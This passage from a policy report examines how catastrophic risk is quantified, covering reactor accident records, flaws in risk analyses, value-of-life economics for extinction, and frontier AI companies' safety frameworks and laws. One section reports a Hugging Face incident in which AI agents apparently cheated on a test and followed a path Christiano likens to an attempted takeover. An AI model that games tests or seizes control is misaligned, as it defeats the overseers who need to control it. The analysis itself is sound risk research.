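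Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that computers had become cheap enough to simulate very long tests. The main doubt was then whether the simulator and the program that checked the results were correct. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than Sizewell B's.

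In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) disagrees with engineers who conclude that regulators should stop asking for software failure rates. He argues that engineers can calculate a rate in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### The record of reactor accidents

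Nuclear power has the best record against which to check calculated frequencies of catastrophe. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, but experts disagree about which accidents to count:

| What counts as an event | Events | Reactor-years per event |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, leaving out Chernobyl as a Soviet design | 2 | 10,000 |
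| All three of these accidents | 3 | 6,700 |
| Reactors that melted in them | 5 | 4,000 |
| The same, plus smaller fuel melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 2,500 |

The three Fukushima reactors failed together, so it makes more sense to count them as one accident when estimating how often accidents happen, but as three when checking a core damage frequency, which is a rate per reactor. Including the early core melts makes the record more complete but less relevant to modern plants.

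Three accidents are also too few to give a precise rate. The true frequency could be anywhere from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300 per reactor-year. If every reactor had exactly met the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000, the expected number of accidents would be two, with a 32 per cent chance of three or more. The record therefore fits the benchmark but not an average of one in 100,000, which would give about a one in 900 chance of three or more accidents.

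Plant owners can fairly reply that reactors have improved, but the industry has run for only about 6,500 reactor-years since Fukushima. Even with no core damage in that time, the record would show only that the rate is below about one in 2,200 per reactor-year. To confirm a rate of one in 10,000 this way, 440 reactors would have to run for nearly 70 years without core damage.

### The 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study

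The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. A press release that year said a person living near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. After a congressman complained about the study's summary, the NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain its error range was too narrow but could not say by how much. The study they reviewed had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt poorly with failures that share a cause. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But the study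 also gave no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, and it often used cautious values where there was uncertainty.

The group still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the findings in January, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and declared the study's overall risk estimate unreliable. Its staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on it.

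Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. American power reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by then, so at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2 per cent. One accident can't disprove that figure, but it makes a much lower one hard to believe. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high. If so, the chance of a core melt by then was about 0.2 per cent.

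That defence also described the study's error range as too narrow by a factor of 13, in line with the Lewis group's main criticism. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper named after the study's report number, cites a milder conclusion from the utilities' research body that the error was not necessarily great.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

A European project that ran from 1998 to 2001 had seven teams assess the same plant to find out how much the results of a risk analysis depend on who does it. The plant stored up to 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia. The teams included Britain's HSE and specialist institutes from France, the Netherlands, Italy, Greece and Finland. They visited the site together, shared the answers to their questions and agreed on common assumptions.

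Even so, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) found large differences in both the frequencies and the consequences that the teams calculated. Some came from the choice of data and physical models, and others from the analysts' judgment, since two people can get different results from the same computer program. The project left out human and managerial factors, and including them would probably have made the differences larger.

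The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, but their rankings could differ completely from those of teams that judged accidents by their consequences alone.

Lauridsen and colleagues also recall an earlier exercise on system reliability, in which each team gave an error range for its answer. The ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. Regulators usually receive just one report, and a regulator who received only one of these would have had far too much confidence in it.

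### Fukushima and the missing flood

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, and the emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, which its owner had designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The water disabled most of the generators and the equipment that distributed their power, and three reactors melted down.

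An invented plant shows what such a flood does to a calculation. It loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two generators fails one time in 100:

- Without floods: 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 200,000 a year.
- With a flood once in 1,000 years that disables the power line and both generators: about 1 in 1,000 a year.

The flood makes the total 200 times higher, although the figures for the power line and the generators are still correct. Buying better generators would hardly lower the total, but putting one on higher ground might. At Fukushima, a single air-cooled generator in a higher position survived and kept two other reactors safe.

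The plant's owner had some warning of the omitted hazard. In 2008 it calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it doubted the assumptions and did not raise its defences. A better model would have helped only if the company had been willing to act on it.

### What a doubtful total is still good for

The Reactor Safety Study supports engineers who value risk assessment more for finding weak points than for estimating total risk. The study identified small leaks and human error as important causes of accidents, but Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. The Three Mile Island accident the following year involved a valve that stuck open and operators who misread the situation and reduced the cooling.

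Comparisons are also more reliable than totals because some errors cancel out. If an analyst underestimates every frequency tenfold, the riskiest sequence is still the riskiest. But omissions can still distort a comparison. An analyst who leaves out floods can't discover that flood protection is the best investment.

Data on components are also often good. Suppose 500 pumps start once a month for ten years, and 60 of the 60,000 starts fail. The failure probability is then about one in 1,000, give or take 25%. The weak part of the risk calculation is usually the list of things that could make several components fail together.

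### When the analysis may be wrong

An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has shown that the risk is this low if the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, the chance of a flawed analysis can matter more than the calculated result. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

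P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The chance that the report has a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, so the true risk is about 1,000 times the reported one.

The chance of a serious flaw in the expert's analysis is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they checked all of them as closely as the leading journals do. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The flaw may be in the arithmetic, the underlying theory or the way the analyst applied the theory.

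Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported risk is close to zero, a flaw in the argument behind it could mean that the true risk is much higher, but not much lower, because there is almost no room below the reported figure. For a reported risk of 10 per cent, the error could go either way. They also argue that a second, independent argument helps answer the objection that no evidence could ever be enough because every argument might be flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

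The formula is more useful for showing that an estimate is overconfident than for producing a new one, because P(X | not A) is itself a guess. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be only about two in a billion.

The argument first concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies it to how courts should treat such fears, and quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the physics must be far larger than that.

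The chance of a mistake in the risk assessment matters equally for the targets in hazardous industries. If one certification in 1,000 contains a mistake that leaves a failure rate of one in a million per hour, such mistakes alone add an average of one in a billion per hour, which is the whole allowance. The certification of the 737 MAX contained a mistake of this kind. And if a developer calculated that its model met the extended British line for extinction, about one in a trillion a year, a regulator would learn very little about the actual risk from the calculation.

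### What AI tests and incidents can bound

AI developers have more test results than any other kind of evidence. If a developer sends 10,000 dangerous requests to a model and it refuses all of them, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the model's failure rate for such requests is below 3 in 10,000.

A developer could go much further because it can test a chatbot faster than people use it, a situation similar to Butler and Finelli's exception. Three billion refused requests would bring the bound down to one in a billion, and at a tenth of a cent each they would cost $3 million. But the result would still hold only for requests like those in the test. The program that marks the answers would also have to make almost no mistakes, which is doubtful even over far fewer than three billion tests.

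Tests can show that a model lacks an ability, which may rule out some kinds of harm if the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out. Touzet and colleagues find that most published estimates of AI risk assess only what models can do, although capability tests can't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

Incident reports cover what happens outside the laboratory, but nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. A count of reported fraud cases, for example, is therefore a minimum, and calculating a rate also requires the number of uses.

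The track record for catastrophes is short. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 without an AI catastrophe. By the same rule as for a clean test, this shows only that the rate is below 3/4 a year, which still allows a chance of up to 53 per cent of at least one catastrophe each year. The record is even weaker evidence about future models, which will have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

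Near misses could supply more data if experts agreed on what counts as one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, though he adds that the AI agents involved did not see humans as obstacles or aim for full control. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, whose authors say they have no special expertise in AI, describes the same incident as cheating. According to the essay, the agents had learned to cheat in training, and the test was badly secured and run with the usual safeguards switched off. Even if everyone accepted the incident as a near miss, an analyst would still have to guess how many near misses there are for each catastrophe.

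### Scenario models with expert estimates

A scenario model for AI works like a probabilistic risk assessment, except that experts supply most of the numbers. An invented example for a biological attack is:

1. Ten groups a year seriously want to carry out such an attack.
2. A model gives useful help to one in ten of them.
3. One in 100 of those groups succeeds in making a weapon.
4. One in ten of those weapons kills a very large number of people.

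The result is 10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 1,000 a year. Suppose each of the four estimates could be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the true figure is roughly between one in ten and one in 100,000 a year. If all the experts err in the same direction, the result could be 10,000 times too high or too low. A regulator with a limit of one in 10,000 a year could not tell whether the developer met it.

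The model can still help a developer choose between safeguards. If a filter stops skilled and unskilled groups equally and halves the number that receive useful help, it also halves the total, whatever the other figures are.

Touzet and colleagues find that the public examples so far usually cover one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, and seldom follow the whole path from the model to the harm. Many also overlook how one step affects the next. They recommend asking experts in a structured way, checking how well calibrated those experts are, and reporting the uncertainty. This should improve the individual estimates, but a scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, so a low total is not an upper limit on the risk.

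### Insiders' odds of catastrophe

People who work on AI also give odds of catastrophe without an explicit model. In September 2026, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. His figures imply that, if no such loss occurs in the first year, the risk rises to about 6 per cent a year over the next two.

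On 9 November he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. In the transcript in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put it at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects a lower risk because he does not think they will go that fast. The coin flip is consistent with the 15 per cent, which also covered slower development.

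Christiano said that any such number was a subjective opinion, because there was no quantitative model or set of similar past cases to consult. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. His opinion deserves some weight because he helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He also told the audience that companies hold the most important evidence. According to Infobae, he said that three METR researchers had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but could not publish their results.

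Waiting will do little to test his forecast. If three years pass without a takeover, someone who gave it a 15 per cent chance and someone who gave it almost none will both have expected that outcome. The evidence will favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1/0.85, or about 1.2.

Critics object that nobody has demonstrated a path to disaster. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* points out that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its likelihood. It cites as an example to follow the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. This is a reasonable standard, but those physicists had a theory of the reactions involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a new AI model will behave, so neither side can settle the matter with a calculation.

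A regulator can doubt Christiano's odds and still be concerned by them. Suppose she gives his 4 per cent for the first year a one in 100 chance of being right, treats the risk as zero otherwise, and thinks that one loss of control in ten would end in extinction. The risk of extinction is then one in 25,000 a year, 4,000 times Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million. With her other assumptions unchanged, she would have to give his estimate less than a one in 400,000 chance of being right to get below that limit.

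## Cost-benefit analysis when everyone could die

A regulator who thinks AI might cause human extinction has to decide how much to spend, or give up, to reduce the risk. Economists usually use cost-benefit analysis for such decisions, which puts a money value on safety and compares it with the cost. Britain's ALARP test uses such a value, with a margin in favour of safety.

### The value of a statistical life

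The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Economists often estimate it from wages. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one carries an extra one in 10,000 chance of death a year and pays $1,420 more. If that is just enough to attract workers, their VSL is $1,420 ÷ (1/10,000) = $14.2 million. Among 10,000 such workers, the extra pay totals $14.2 million a year and the extra risk causes one death on average. The VSL therefore measures what people accept for a small risk, not what anyone would accept for certain death.

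Real jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so economists have to separate the effect of danger on wages from the effects of those other differences. Workers may also misjudge the risk, and people who mind danger least may choose the most dangerous jobs. Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people what they would pay for, say, a safer car. But respondents don't have to spend the money, and they often name similar sums for risk reductions of very different sizes.

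The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department adjusts it for changes in prices and real incomes.

### From one life to eight billion

Multiplying the American value of a statistical life (VSL), $14.2 million, by eight billion people gives about $114 quadrillion. That is about 1,000 years of world output, which is roughly $115 trillion a year. The American value is too high for poorer countries, but if the VSL varied in proportion to income, the total would still be about 167 years of world output, because the VSL is about 167 times American output per person.

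Nobody could pay either sum, and neither is the price of human survival. The VSL measures how people trade money against small risks, and someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death usually can't pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death. The compensation people would need to accept a risk also rises much faster than the risk. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a formula that shows this. For someone who values their life at about 100 times their normal consumption, it gives:

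| Chance of death | Extra consumption needed to accept it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 per cent |
| 1 in 200 | 99 per cent |
| 9 in 1,000 | 891 per cent |
| 1 in 100 or more | No amount is enough |

The level of risk that no amount of money can compensate for depends on the inputs, but a price for small risks clearly can't be scaled up to certain death. That price also comes from choices in which one person's death leaves everyone else alive. A worker who dies in a dangerous job can leave her extra pay to her family, but nobody would be left to inherit it after extinction.

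The total is still useful when the risk to each person is small. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner discussed very unlikely disasters, so sudden and harmful that they seem to break with everything before them. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that Posner used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid such risks. For example, at the American value of life, eliminating a one in 10 million yearly chance of extinction is worth $1.42 a year to each person, or about $11.4 billion a year worldwide.

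### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A calculation like Posner's needs a probability, and Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the uncertainty about that probability could dominate everything else. If an analyst knows how widely outcomes vary, she may be able to show that the worst ones are too unlikely to matter. But if she has to estimate the variation from limited data, it may be much larger than she thinks. Allowing for that possibility raises the probability she assigns to extreme outcomes and gives the distribution a "fat tail", in which probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse.

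Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption can then grow without limit. An invented example shows how a similar problem arises for expected losses. Suppose that each tenfold fall in consumption does about ten times as much harm as the previous one:

| Consumption falls to | Harm | Chance, fatter tail | Expected harm | Chance, thinner tail | Expected harm |
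|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

The total settles at about 0.011 with the thinner tail, but with the fatter tail each further step adds another 0.01, so the total grows without limit.

Weitzman made the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from something like a VSL for civilisation as a whole. The result depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. His main example was climate change, and he guessed there was a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C of warming. He also listed runaway computer systems as a possible catastrophe, though he thought climate change more worrying.

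### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that the result requires more than a fat tail. The tail must be very fat compared with people's aversion to risk, and the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second assumption unrealistic. Under it, society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the chance of impact were 10^−1,000,000.

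He also looked for evidence of how fat the tail is. Ice cores suggested an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. In economic records from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, the worst slumps were too rare for the theorem to apply unless people were much more averse to risk than they usually seem. He added that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing we can do would prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect our choice between policies.

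Weitzman had already answered part of this in his 2009 paper, where he argued that if an analyst replaces infinity with a very large number, the result still depends on where the analyst sets the limit. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

Nordhaus has the better argument about infinity, but his evidence doesn't apply to AI. A new model has no long physical record like the one ice cores provide for climate, and economic records can't be used to estimate the probability of a disaster with no survivors. For people alive today, extinction has a finite cost if they value their lives at a finite amount. The probability is then the most uncertain part of the calculation.

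### Several catastrophes at once

Governments face possible catastrophes besides AI, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that governments should not assess these one at a time, because averting them all may be a mistake even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* illustrates this with two accidents that each cost 35 per cent of a person's income to prevent. He would pay up to 40 per cent to prevent either one, so each is worth preventing on its own. But after paying to prevent the first, he is poorer and would pay at most 33 per cent to prevent the second, so he should prevent only one.

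This matters less for cheap measures. Protection from one danger is also worth less to someone who will probably die from another. If nuclear war had an even chance of killing everyone next year, eliminating a later AI risk would be worth about half as much.

### What the calculation leaves out

The VSL measures what living people would pay for their own safety, so it gives no weight to future generations. Counting them could make the estimated loss many times larger. Shulman and Thornley warn that one prominent argument based on the interests of future people goes too far, because it implies that the present generation should reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices. They think democratic governments can't use that argument and don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to reduce catastrophic risk.

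Cost-benefit analysis also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. An AI company's owners might become very rich from a model that endangers people who never use it. Economists sometimes defend such a result by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers, but compensation would be impossible after extinction.

Finally, a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the value of waiting. If a developer delays a model that turns out to be safe, the world loses some time, but nobody can correct the mistake of releasing a model that causes extinction.

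### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figures.

The best policy is to keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that threshold is 10. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. This is below the threshold, so the policy allows some further use of AI.

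How much risk is worth accepting depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, a common assumption in economics, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In Jones's model, society should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. Society should then stop using AI after four and a half years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, growth divided by risk is only 5, and society should stop immediately for either value of γ.

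His second model assumes a single chance of extinction when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting:

| γ | AI brings 10 per cent growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10 per cent growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
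| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth adds little, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to that ceiling. Longer lives add much more. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan from 100 to 200 years, a planner who counted every year of life equally would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction, because a 50 per cent chance of living 200 years gives the same expected lifespan as a certain 100 years.

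The model's results therefore depend mostly on the value of extra consumption and on whether AI would make people live longer. The model also implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people because they gain more from growth, though only if the growth reaches them. Jones acknowledges that he treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower all the figures in the table.

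The model also leaves out the option of waiting until researchers have made AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds that option, along with growth that doesn't depend on deploying advanced AI. Allowing for such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

### Jones on safety spending

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person.

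His baseline assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years and that spending could eliminate up to half of that risk. Spending a full year's national output would remove half of that avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the average optimum was 8.1 per cent. In about a third of the simulations, the optimum was zero, usually because the risk was low or the spending ineffective. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

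The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of annual output for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of output. The model treats output as equal to consumption, about $56,000 a person, so the programme would cost each person about $88,000. It would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the value of a remaining lifetime with one year of costs instead of ten. If all ten years were included, the first dollar would buy roughly 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend at the baseline would be zero. Tripling the value at stake, as Jones does to include one future generation, would make some spending worthwhile again.

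His broader point does not depend on the 15.8 per cent. A programme that cost each American $100 a year for ten years, or about $34 billion a year, would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Whether any programme could do that is an empirical question. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right number.

### When extinction outweighs everything else

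Homeland Security Newswire objects that including extinction in the comparison makes nearly every precaution look worth its price, but this is not true if the calculation counts only people alive today and the probability is very low. At the American value of a statistical life (VSL), eliminating a one in a trillion yearly chance of extinction is worth about $114,000 a year to the whole world. Also counting 10 million billion future people at the same value raises this to $142 billion a year.

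Large benefits can dominate the analysis in the same way. When Jones gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI halves the death rate and brings infinite consumption, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90 per cent. Cost-benefit analysis needs some limits here, because different assumptions can make it justify almost any precaution or almost any gamble.

One option is bounded utility, which limits how much good or harm any outcome can count for. This prevents infinite wealth or infinite loss from determining the result, and it explains why Jones's acceptable risks are low when γ is 2 or 3. However, somebody has to choose the bound, and limiting each person's well-being does not limit the number of future people.

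Analysts could instead ignore any probability below a fixed level. Weitzman called such cut-offs "arbitrary and problematic", because they discard the outcomes that may matter most. An analyst could also exclude a danger by dividing it into scenarios that each fall below the cut-off.

Stuart Russell has proposed a maximum permitted probability of extinction of one in 100 million a year. This limit would apply however large the benefits were, and regulators could use cost-benefit analysis for risks below it. It would protect people who bear the risk without sharing the gains, and nobody would have to put a monetary value on humanity's survival. But a strict limit might delay medical advances that would save many lives, and regulators would still need a credible estimate of the risk.

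A separate rule for irreversible losses could require developers to wait while further research can still reduce the risk substantially. Weitzman worried that a general precautionary principle might "freeze all progress if taken too literally", so such a rule would need a test for when to stop waiting. A possible test follows from Jones's figures. If AI would halve a yearly death rate of 1 per cent, an extra 0.5 per cent of the population dies in each year of delay. Counting only people alive today, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points.

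## Frontier AI developers compared with these industries

The eight safety regimes differ on all five questions that help to judge a risk target:

| Regime | Who chose it | What they based it on | Unit | Evidence | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor safety goals | The NRC's Commission | 0.1 per cent of ordinary risks of death | Risk of death per person per year | Probabilistic risk assessment | Goal |
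| British tolerability framework | HSE | Death rates in dangerous jobs, and a tenth of that for the public | Risk of death per person per year | Mostly good practice, sometimes risk estimates | Numbers are policy, ALARP is law |
| One-in-a-million cancer risk | FDA | Judgment about what would not noticeably add to cancer | Cancer risk per lifetime | Animal tests, extrapolated to low doses | Binding for tests of animal drugs, a starting point elsewhere |
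| Aviation | British, then other regulators | Accident records, divided among 100 failure conditions | Probability per failure condition per flight hour | Component data, plus development rules for software | Guidance on a binding rule |
| Process plants | Usually the company | Regulators' figures, death rates or its own judgment | Accidents per year, or risk per worker | Layer of protection analysis | Company policy under a general legal duty |
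| European railways | Engineers, the EU or the company | The existing system, or the lowest natural death rate | Deaths per journey or per year, failures per hour | Accident records, comparison or calculation | Binding process, mostly optional numbers |
| F-N limits | HSE and the Dutch government | One political decision in Britain, rules for filling stations in the Netherlands | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths per site | Risk calculations | Guidance |
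| Design basis threat | The NRC's Commission | Intelligence about attackers | None | Mock attacks | Binding |

Public authorities chose most of these figures, while chemical companies and some railways choose their own. The rules tend to be most binding where someone can check compliance directly. For example, an inspector can stage a mock attack or compare a worker's radiation dose with the legal limit, but nobody can measure a reactor's core damage frequency.

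Frontier AI companies choose their own thresholds, rarely explain how they arrived at them, and usually define them by a model's abilities instead of the frequency of harm. Their evidence comes mainly from their own tests, and the thresholds are mostly voluntary.

### What developers say about tolerable risk

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored below 10.

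None of the twelve companies states a tolerance that combines severity with probability. Some do describe severity:

- xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.
- OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Meta lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of danger, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.
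- Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define it.

An attack that killed 500 people would be far above xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's. Neither company states what probability of such an attack it would accept.

Other companies rate risks in words. Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. In 2025 Anthropic judged that there was a "very low" risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Such words avoid false precision when an estimate is rough, but they hide disagreement. Two reviewers could both call a risk "low" when one means a chance of one in 100 a year and the other means one in 100,000. Over ten years, the first reviewer would be accepting a chance of about 10 per cent and the second a chance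 of one in 10,000.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues left out system cards, which report test results for a particular model, because they describe one release rather than a lasting commitment. The researchers work at SaferAI, which also developed the scoring standard and helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its policy. But they published their reasons for every score, and readers can easily check that a document contains no probability.

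Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored highest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier versions also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Semafor reported that Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

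Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition, is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, which outsiders may review. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the company's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers since April 2026. These arrangements give outsiders more to examine but do not define how much risk is acceptable.

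### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The amount of computation, like a radiation dose, is fairly easy to measure. The threshold determines which companies have extra duties but doesn't limit how much risk they may create. Koessler and colleagues note that the Act requires safety measures to be proportionate to the risks, taking into account their severity and probability.

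A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the EU's code of practice. It must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. Ziosi and colleagues write that the code calls for risk modelling, monitoring after release and, under specified conditions, independent outside assessors. But the code sets no maximum probability of harm, so each company decides what it will accept.

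California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to be vague, because prosecutors could more easily test a promise to keep the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack below 1 per cent a year than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines how severe a catastrophe must be but not how likely it may be.

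On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could put all three in place without stating a probability.

### Thresholds that researchers have proposed

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues suggested using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, but they did not propose a number. Whoever chooses one would have to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how cautious to be about uncertainty.

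Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, offer two numbers as illustrations. One is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that an AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The other shows how a company could turn a tolerance into a working rule:

1. The company accepts a chance of less than 1 per cent a year that its model causes $500 million in damage.
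2. Experts estimate that the risk would exceed this if a model solved 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and thieves could easily steal it.
3. When a model reaches 60 per cent, the company must therefore protect it at the third of RAND's five security levels.
4. If the company cannot do so, it stops development until it can.

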